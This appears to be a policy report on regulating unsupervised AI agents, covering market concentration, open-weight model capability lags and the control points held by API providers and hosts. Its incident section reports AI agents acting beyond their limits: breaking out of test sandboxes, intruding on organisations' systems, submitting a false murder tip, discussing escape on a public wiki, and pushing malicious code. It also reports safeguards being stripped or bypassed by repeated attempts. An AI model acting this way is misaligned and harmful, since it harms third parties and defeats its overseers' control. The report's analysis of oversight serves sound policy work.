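Economists often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the index hardly changes if the data leave out the smallest ones.

For Menlo's 2025 shares, the three named developers give

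40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770.

Even if a single firm had the remaining 12%, that would add only 144 to the index. With the 2026 shares, the index rises to 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067.

In the cloud market, Amazon, Microsoft and Google contribute 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The six firms with shares of 2% to 4% add 53, and the twelve with about 1% add 12, bringing the total to 1,358. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.5 for models in 2026 and 7.4 for clouds.

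The apparent advantage of a rule on model companies, that a regulator would have fewer of them to supervise, depends on measuring the model market by money. Shares of requests on OpenRouter give an index of about 1,630, not far above the figure for clouds. On Vercel's gateway in April 2026, the largest developers' shares gave an index of about 4,300 by spending but 2,400 by tokens, for the same customers.

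### Concentration and coverage

In a concentrated market, a rule can reach most ordinary customers by covering a few companies, but an operator who wants to avoid the rule needs only one supplier it doesn't cover, however small.

Suppose the three largest model developers serve 950 of 1,000 agents, and a rule covers only those three. If the operators of 50 agents are determined to run them unsupervised, they can all move to developers the rule doesn't cover. The rule would still cover about 90% of agents, but none of the 50 it was meant to stop.

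Exempting small companies, as many regulations do to save them paperwork, would therefore have a different effect here than in most markets. Exempting the smallest 5% of suppliers would hardly change the rule's coverage of careful businesses, but it would let everyone else switch to an exempt supplier.

Thresholds would also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Google had 38% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and DeepSeek less than 1%. By July, Google had fallen to 11% and DeepSeek had risen to about 25%. A rule that named every developer with at least 10% in April would have missed DeepSeek, which ranked second in July.

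Many customers could change suppliers with little preparation. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the large companies they surveyed were using or testing three or more model families. On Vercel's gateway, teams that made over ten million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average.

Some of this switching is automatic. Vercel reports that about 3.5% of requests succeed only after a first attempt fails and the gateway tries another route. If a model provider enforced a limit by returning an error, a gateway with a similar setting might pass the agent's next call to another company before the operator noticed.

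A scaffold runs as well on a $4 server from an obscure company as on one from Amazon, but a small model company may have no model that can do the agent's work. How often an open-weight model would be good enough is a separate question.

Market shares hardly matter if an operator needs one particular closed model. For example, Anthropic decides who may sell Claude Fable 5.2, so a rule on Anthropic and its authorised resellers would cover all legitimate access to it. No hosting provider has similar control over who may sell servers.

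### Coverage of the four arrangements

The table below shows how two rules would apply to each of the four ways of assembling an agent. The first would apply to every company that runs a model for customers, whether or not it developed the model. The second would apply to every company that rents out computers, including GPU hosts. The entries hold only if the company is within the regulator's jurisdiction.

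| Arrangement | Rule on companies that run models | Rule on companies that rent out computers |
|---|---|---|
| Own machine, closed API | Reaches every model call | Does not reach the agent |
| Rented server, closed API | Reaches every model call | Reaches the server, if the host can recognise the agent |
| Open-weight model through an inference service | Reaches every call, but only while the operator stays with a service under the rule | Reaches a rented scaffold server, and the service's GPU host if it rents its chips |
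| Open-weight model on the operator's own or rented chips | Does not reach the agent | Reaches any rented chips or server, but nothing if the operator owns both |

If the first rule applied only to developers of closed models, it would cover the first two rows but not the third. That is about 81% of American enterprises' use by tokens, but only 31% of OpenRouter's. Extending the rule to every inference service would cover the rest of OpenRouter's traffic, because a company other than the operator always runs the model. Some of those companies would be abroad, but the public rankings do not show how many.

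The second rule nominally covers every row except the first. It is weak in the second row because the host seldom knows that a server is running an agent, and the operator can move the scaffold to a laptop. In the third row, a GPU host could stop one agent only by shutting down the inference service for all its customers.

Rented chips, in the fourth row, are the only case where a hosting rule reaches a model that an API rule cannot. This is the best argument for covering GPU hosts, even if the rule exempts scaffold hosts.

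The share of agent activity in the fourth row is unknown. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and that no central service can measure this use. The falling share of small models on OpenRouter might therefore mean that people have stopped using them or have moved them to their own machines.

The market figures also don't separate the first row from the second. Model providers could make a rough estimate, because each call arrives from a network address, and many addresses belong to known hosting companies. This would show how many agents using closed models a hosting rule could reach at all. But it would count a scaffold running at home as hosted if the operator sent its calls through a rented relay.

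### Companies at both points

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell both hosting and access to models. Google also develops the Gemini models. Vercel (2026) ranked Google's Vertex AI third, Amazon Bedrock fourth and Microsoft's Azure AI eighth among the most popular model suppliers on its gateway in May 2026.

The overlap is also growing because model developers are becoming cloud providers. Synergy now counts Anthropic and OpenAI among the twenty largest cloud providers, and SpaceX entered the top ten after buying xAI. Alibaba and Tencent, which also appear in Synergy's figures, develop their own models.

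Large customers may nevertheless be relying less on the clouds for access to models. Wang and colleagues report that about 80% of the companies they surveyed were comfortable using models hosted by the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. The survey measured willingness, so the share of model calls that pass through the clouds could be quite different.

A company that sells both hosting and model access can connect the two only when the operator buys both from it. If the shop rents its server from Amazon and buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon could stop the model calls, the server or both. But an operator can deliberately buy the two services from different companies at almost no cost.

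When one company is both the hosting provider and the model API provider, a rule would also have to say whether action against a customer in one role carries over to the other. Otherwise Amazon might suspend a customer's server for breaking an autonomy limit but still answer that customer's Bedrock calls after they move the scaffold to a laptop.

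## How far can open-weight models replace a restricted API?

A limit on closed models restrains an operator only if no open-weight model can do the same work. By most measurements, the best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models did three to eight months earlier. That gap probably doesn't matter for an agent that answers email, but it may matter for a multi-stage cyberattack or several days of unattended engineering, at least until open-weight models catch up. But the best open-weight models are too large for most operators to run themselves, so a rule that applies to the inference services selling access could still reach many operators.

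### The lag on general tests

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the leading models by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months for the year so far. Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into one scale. For each day in a period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

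The result depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This lenient test gives a lag of four months, and requiring a higher score in the main calculation would make it six. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 represents about seven months of progress.

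Raschka (2026) measured the lag more recently in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so a figure from release day understates the usual lag. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

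The lag does not seem to be falling steadily towards zero. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a downward trend on a related Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would vanish on 3 December, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin himself doubted the forecast. The average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout.

### The lag on cyber tests

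The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, which range from needing little security knowledge to needing over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

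The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI has fewer tests of this kind, so it regards the network result as weaker evidence.

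The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the cost of one run with Opus.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

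These tests are easier than real attacks in some ways, because the simulated network has no defenders and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm. They still show that an unsupervised agent running on a downloadable model can sometimes break into a small, badly protected network once it has initial access.

The most recent estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

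### Long tasks without help

Long tasks matter most for autonomy restrictions, but there is less evidence about them. The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running.

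Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and put the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months. In that time, the length of tasks that closed models can manage grows by a factor of 1.74, so when a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model should manage about seven-hour tasks. But METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, so Mozilla had little recent data on open-weight models. METR also warns that its tests become unreliable above 16 hours.

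*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared open-weight and closed models on four benchmarks of agent work, including web research and software engineering. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the combined score, although the firm still preferred Fable for its own daily work.

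Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes 100 steps in a row 37% of the time. At 97% per step, it succeeds only 5% of the time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes such a gap. The security company ran Kimi K3 on its own installation and found that the model knew enough about cybersecurity but was less dependable than the best closed models over long operations. Kimi K3 was still the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved one.

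Results from actual use also show progress. The service Agent Arena ranks models by signs of success in people's agent sessions, such as whether users confirm that a task is finished or complain about it. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to Wen Zhou's *Moonshot AI opens the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

### Why the estimates disagree

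Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions are not published, and four to six months behind on public ones. Public scores can be inflated if developers train a model on similar problems or fail to remove the test from the training data. But the true gap may be smaller than the private tests suggest, because testers often use outside inference services for open-weight models, and a badly configured service can make a model perform worse.

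CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers, and still found a large gap between it and GPT-5.5 on a private test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public set of school mathematics competition problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 78.0%. The mathematics test was too easy to separate the models, and a combined index that includes many such tests can make them look closer than they are on hard, unfamiliar work.

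The estimated gap also depends on how an index weights its tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's scale. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so the smaller figure may be more relevant to an operator whose agent does that kind of work.

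Studies also test different models at different times. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released less than two months later, matched a closed model that was six months old. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind and thought the lag was at least four. Most of the 2026 evidence on demanding work fits a lag of four to seven months. The lag is shorter for popular uses such as coding and longer for unfamiliar problems.

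### What a delay is worth

Suppose open-weight models reach a capability *L* months after closed models do. During those months, anyone who wants the capability has to use a closed model, so a rule on closed-model APIs covers every operator who uses it. After that, the rule covers only operators who choose to stay with closed models. AISI describes the interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same capability without safeguards.

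The interval begins when the closed model appears, even if the rule comes later. If *L* is six months and a government needs four months to write and introduce the rule, only two months of exclusive coverage remain. A government that waits to see what a new model can do before it starts legislating will probably miss the whole interval.

If a rule targets a fixed capability, such as completing a 32-step network attack without help, open-weight models catch up after *L* months. A rule that targets whatever models are best at the time always covers the latest *L* months of progress. For example, if the best models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and *L* is six months, the rule always covers the top 7 points, which open-weight models have not yet reached. Any particular capability still drops out of that range after six months.

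The moving rule therefore suits risks that come from the newest abilities. It does little about risks that need only an adequate model, such as a fraudulent agent that writes convincing emails all night. Most autonomy restrictions limit how long an agent runs or require a person to approve its actions. Open-weight models can already run a simple loop unsupervised, so *L* has already passed for the online shop's email agent.

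Nobody knows *L* yet for the newest closed models, because a lag can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. Until then, it can only be forecast. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would match it between 6.6 and 12.5 months after that launch. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Claude Fable 5 about five months after Fable's release in June. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are about equally capable, as scaling01 estimates, Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos Preview about seven months after its launch, near the early end of the forecast. However, the index measures general ability, and the lag on cyberattacks could be longer.

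Restrictions can also change *L*. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has traced several such efforts to Chinese companies. A limit on API use could slow the progress of open-weight models if it also made it harder to collect outputs in bulk. US limits on Chinese companies' access to rented chips could also slow it. Nobody knows how much progress depends on distillation, so it is uncertain how much an API limit would slow these models.

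Preparation helps only if defenders finish in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser using security fixes that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A rule on closed models could not have prevented this, because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model.

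### Does restriction drive operators away?

Opponents of an API rule can argue that it would send operators to models that nobody monitors. If Anthropic made the shop's owner confirm once every 50 calls, the owner could confirm four times a day or switch the agent to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Switching would also cut the model bill from $790 to $230 a month with caching. The agent would keep working unsupervised, and Anthropic would no longer see its calls. If enough operators switched, regulators would know less about unattended agents than before the rule.

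Many developers could switch easily. In a survey reported by Mozilla, 50% of developers used both open-weight and closed models, 29% only open-weight ones and 21% only closed ones. But professional developers put open-weight models into finished products less often, by 12 percentage points. The obstacles respondents named included infrastructure costs (27%), maintenance (24%) and difficulty with deployment or hosting (23%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it has reason to emphasise that last figure, but an inference service can largely remove the main obstacles it found.

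Organisations with an urgent need can switch too. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Other evidence suggests that operators would rather switch to another closed model if they can. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, developers who had been evaluating it reportedly went back to GPT-5.5 or earlier Claude models. Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but they gained that share when no general limit on autonomy existed, so lower prices and better models are more likely reasons than a desire to avoid rules.

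The price difference gives a rough idea of how much restriction operators would accept. An owner who stays with Fable 5.2 presumably thinks it is worth at least the extra $560 a month, or has not got round to switching. Requiring four clicks a day may not make that owner switch, but a ban on unattended runs probably would, because it would remove the main reason for having the agent. The risk that operators will switch to open-weight models is therefore a strong argument against bans that apply only to closed models, and a weaker one against light conditions.

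How far open-weight models can replace a restricted API also depends on where operators run them. If the shop's owner moves to an inference service that has to apply the same limit, the bill will be lower but the agent will be just as restricted. Governments have not always treated open-weight models the same way as others. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks does not so far appear to include open-weight ones.

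### The hardware for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face for anyone to run, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported, but running them takes far more than a download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, a common form of compression, they fill

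2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

At the usual two bytes each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. The model uses only about 104 billion of them to produce any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the chips need to hold all of them.

An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI350X have 288 each. A server with eight chips therefore holds about 1.1 or 2.3 terabytes. These are the minimum numbers of servers for the weights alone:

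| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Servers with eight H200s | Servers with eight B300s or MI350Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 TB | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.8 TB | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 2 | 1 |

The chips also need memory for the text of every conversation in progress. One server of the newer type has about 900 gigabytes left for this after loading the smallest version of Kimi. Five H200 servers could barely hold the largest version and would have almost no memory left for conversations.

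At DigitalOcean's list prices, two H200 servers cost $71.52 an hour, or about $51,500 for 30 days. One newer server costs at least $24 an hour, or $17,280 for 30 days. Running the shop's agent through an API would cost $230 over the same period. Renting makes sense for a company with a large fleet of agents, or for someone willing to pay about 75 times as much to keep an inference service from seeing the prompts.

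An unattended agent does not need quick answers, so its operator could run the model more cheaply in a large server's ordinary memory, without using a GPU host. At half a byte per parameter, the processor has to read about 52 gigabytes for each token it writes. If it can read 500 gigabytes a second, it could write at most about ten tokens a second. The agent's 200 answers of 1,000 tokens would then take at least five and a half hours a day, and reading its long prompts would add to that. This is too slow for a busy fleet but might be enough for one agent.

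### A second group of API providers

Because of these costs, most people who want to use a large open-weight model pay an inference service to run it. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence that lets other companies run it on their own equipment.

According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, one of these services, handled over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. That would be enough for about four million agents as busy as the shop's. A rule covering only developers of closed models would not apply to any of this traffic.

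An inference service could count an agent's steps, run classifiers, cap spending or close accounts, just as Anthropic could. It could also retrain the model to stop and ask for confirmation. However, it has less reason to do so than the developer of a closed model, because its customers can buy the same model elsewhere. If it interrupts their agents, it may lose those customers without making anyone safer.

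It is unclear how much these services monitor in practice. Some promise not to store any text, a policy called zero data retention. METR uses only these services when it tests open-weight models, because its test questions have to stay private. An operator who wants to hide what an agent is doing could also choose one.

The models' own safeguards provide little backup. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but complied after a few repeated attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Operators who have the weights can also remove a model's tendency to refuse, and CAISI says that safeguards on any open-weight model can be circumvented this way. Presumably they could remove a trained habit of asking for confirmation too. Once people have downloaded the weights, a developer cannot withdraw them the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

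GPU hosts matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Many inference services and most operators who run a large model themselves rent their chips. A GPU host knows who rents a server big enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could ask these customers whether they run models for other people, and require those who do to apply an autonomy limit. If a customer runs the model only for its own agents, the host could ask for a commitment but could not easily check it.

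### Models that run on a laptop

People can run smaller models without any of these companies. Google's Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. To keep up with the shop's email, the laptop would have to read 10,000 new tokens and write 1,000 every 7.2 minutes, an average of about 23 tokens read and 2.3 written per second. A laptop with fast memory can probably do that.

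Replacing a restricted API with an open-weight model means using a weaker model. In September 2026, Mozilla compared the best open-weight models for different kinds of hardware on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best one for a single GPU scored 23 points below. A shop owner might accept occasional poor replies, but an agent that runs unsupervised for days needs to make very few mistakes.

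Small models also improve quickly. An August 2025 study listed by Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models of a year earlier, or sometimes more recent ones. If that is still true, control over a given capability weakens in stages. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and for about six months only closed models could match it on CAISI's overall measure. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched it in June 2026, so operators could get GLM-5.2 from any inference service or run it on rented chips. By about the end of 2026, a model of similar ability should fit on a home computer, where neither an API rule nor a hosting rule would reach it.

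## In recorded incidents, who noticed the agent and who stopped it?

Anthropic found and stopped the customer misuse described below, though some of it had gone on for weeks. AI companies did worse with agents they ran themselves. Anthropic took ten weeks to notice that one of its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police, and about seven months to find one of four break-ins by other agents. No commercial hosting company seems to have acted first in any of these cases, but hosts publish so little about what they find that this is weak evidence.

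| Case | Where the scaffold ran | Model | Who noticed first | How long it took | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data thieves, 2026 | Unclear, though one rented ten Amazon servers | Claude | Apparently Anthropic | One stolen key worked for about three weeks | Anthropic |
| Lone political hacker, spring 2026 | Unclear | Claude | Apparently Anthropic | Stolen keys worked for a month | Anthropic |
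| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Unclear | Claude | Apparently Anthropic | At least a month | Anthropic |
| Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests, from January 2026 | Test environments built by a partner | Claude | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Up to about seven months | Apparently nobody, as the runs were over |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic's test system | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic, in old logs | 72 days | Apparently nobody, as the run was over |
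| Messages on a German wiki, summer 2026 | Probably OpenAI's test systems | OpenAI models | The wiki's moderator | Unclear for OpenAI | Unclear |
| Hacking exercises at AISI, July 2026 | AISI's own machines | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 | Apparently an outside programmer, then AISI | At most three days | AISI |
| Agent on a hobbyist network, May 2026 | Unclear, but it used Amazon servers | Unknown | Members of the network | The same day for members, about a day for the operator | The operator |
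| Accounting agent | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear | About an hour | Unclear |

### Misuse by customers

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had AI agents carry out the attacks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, the use of agents to carry out attacks has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos.

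A Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, came closest to the agent use that an autonomy restriction is meant to limit. It targeted roughly fifty organisations. Thirteen of its agents gathered material from websites on a fixed schedule, and some of its other work continued while the operators were away. One automated search found more than a dozen possible software flaws in a month, so the group had probably been active for at least that long when Anthropic banned its accounts.

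Anthropic banned the group for what its agents were doing, and would presumably have done the same if a person had approved every step. Most of the attackers in the report supervised their agents to some degree, by choosing the targets and reviewing the stolen data. In a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, the operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions. A ban on fully autonomous agents might not have covered these operations, even though the agents did most of the work.

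Several attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one for roughly three weeks. A politically motivated French-speaking hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media. These periods are only a rough guide to how long detection took, because Anthropic may have spent part of the time investigating.

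Stolen keys also weaken some of the measures a provider can take. The provider sees the thief's calls under the name of the customer who owns the key, so vetting customers does not help if the thief has a vetted customer's key. Cancelling the key also stops the owner's programs until the owner installs a new key.

Three weeks is much longer than the thieves needed. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another case, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's bans therefore protected possible later victims more than earlier ones.

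Some of these attackers also depended on hosting companies. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran ten Amazon servers, and the Russian group used disposable rented ones. Anthropic says its own investigators identified the operations. The hosts may have seen only busy servers much like those of other customers.

### Agents that AI companies ran themselves

When Anthropic tests an agent, it can have the scaffold's records as well as the model's, so it can see more of what the agent does than it can with a customer's agent. Anthropic still missed harmful actions for a long time.

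In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model submitted an invented eyewitness account at about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, and Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from filling in forms.

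The police didn't notice the tip either, because it went to spam and never reached an investigator. They later criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unauthorised actions on outside websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

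Counting calls, tokens or network traffic would not have revealed this tip, because the agent had filled in one form with a few sentences. To recognise the problem, a person or a classifier had to read the text and realise that the agent could not have witnessed anything.

The four break-ins took longer to find. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were involved. Willison (2026) noted that the earliest incident dated from April.

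That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across the transcripts in August while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

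In all four cases, Claude's instructions described its surroundings as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration and also needed monitoring that could intervene during a run. A search of old transcripts can only show what an agent has already done.

Anthropic had not yet found the police tip when it published the results of the large search on 9 September. It considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins, so a search for break-ins could easily have missed it. Anthropic could search again because it had kept the transcripts. It could not do this for a customer with zero data retention, except in any flagged material it had kept.

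For about two months, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki about programming, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, probably sent during internal tests of the agents' hacking abilities.

The wiki's moderator was the first to notice the agents' activity. Business Today (2026) reported that the moderator saw spam posts on 2 June, and that by 16 June the activity had grown to thousands of edits within a week. For six weeks the moderator spent part of every evening deleting pages one by one while the agents kept posting.

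Reuters reported that outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis in this way. In a Reuters report that day, Satter wrote that OpenAI officials had already known about the German case for weeks. It is unclear whether OpenAI's own monitoring had found the activity or someone had told the company about it.

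The breakout that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July ended with its agents breaking into Hugging Face. It is also unclear who first noticed the break-in. According to DW, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had used a substantial amount of computing power to find a way to reach the internet. A company can measure computing power without reading transcripts, but the extra use did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents before they got out.

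### AISI's hacking exercises

The UK's AI Security Institute stopped its agents much sooner. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs of simulated hacking exercises. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub.

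On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, so they acted at both control points.

AISI was both the operator and the scaffold host, and it was alerted by network traffic, which any host can observe. Of these cases, this one gives the best evidence that monitoring a server can expose a harmful agent without anyone reading its prompts. However, the unexpected traffic stood out because AISI knew what its machines were for, while a commercial host has many customers whose traffic it cannot predict. AISI's staff also had to read the agent's records to find out what it had done, and a commercial host normally would not have access to those.

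AISI was probably not the first to notice. A maintainer of the software project, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, refused the agent's code. The agent reacted to a public challenge to its code, so someone must have made that challenge before AISI ended the run.

Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had already posted. AISI told GitHub, and the two organisations worked together to clean up the material. AISI has since begun building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, because its existing system was designed for general security and produced an alert only afterwards.

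The case is not a fair test of the model providers. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably received the model calls, but AISI had permission to disable the classifiers that would normally have checked them.

### Runaway bills

On 9 May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, so that it could index the network. The agent had a key to its operator's Amazon cloud account. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes how members discussed the agent the same morning and told it to ask its owner for permission to write code. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and had an Amazon bill of $6,531.30.

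The operator explained that the cost was too high and the card had many charges, according to Kelly, who wrote about the episode for the software company Waxell. About an hour later, the network's members received an email about the bill, with a request for donations. Kelly cautions that the story is based on Lan Tian's account and the operator's own statements.

The account had spent about $272 an hour. The shop's $4 server would take 136 years to cost as much as the account had spent in total. Amazon had to record this use to charge for it, but a host cannot tell from a large bill alone whether the customer has made a mistake or needs the capacity. The operator could tell it was a mistake, and noticed it because of the card charges.

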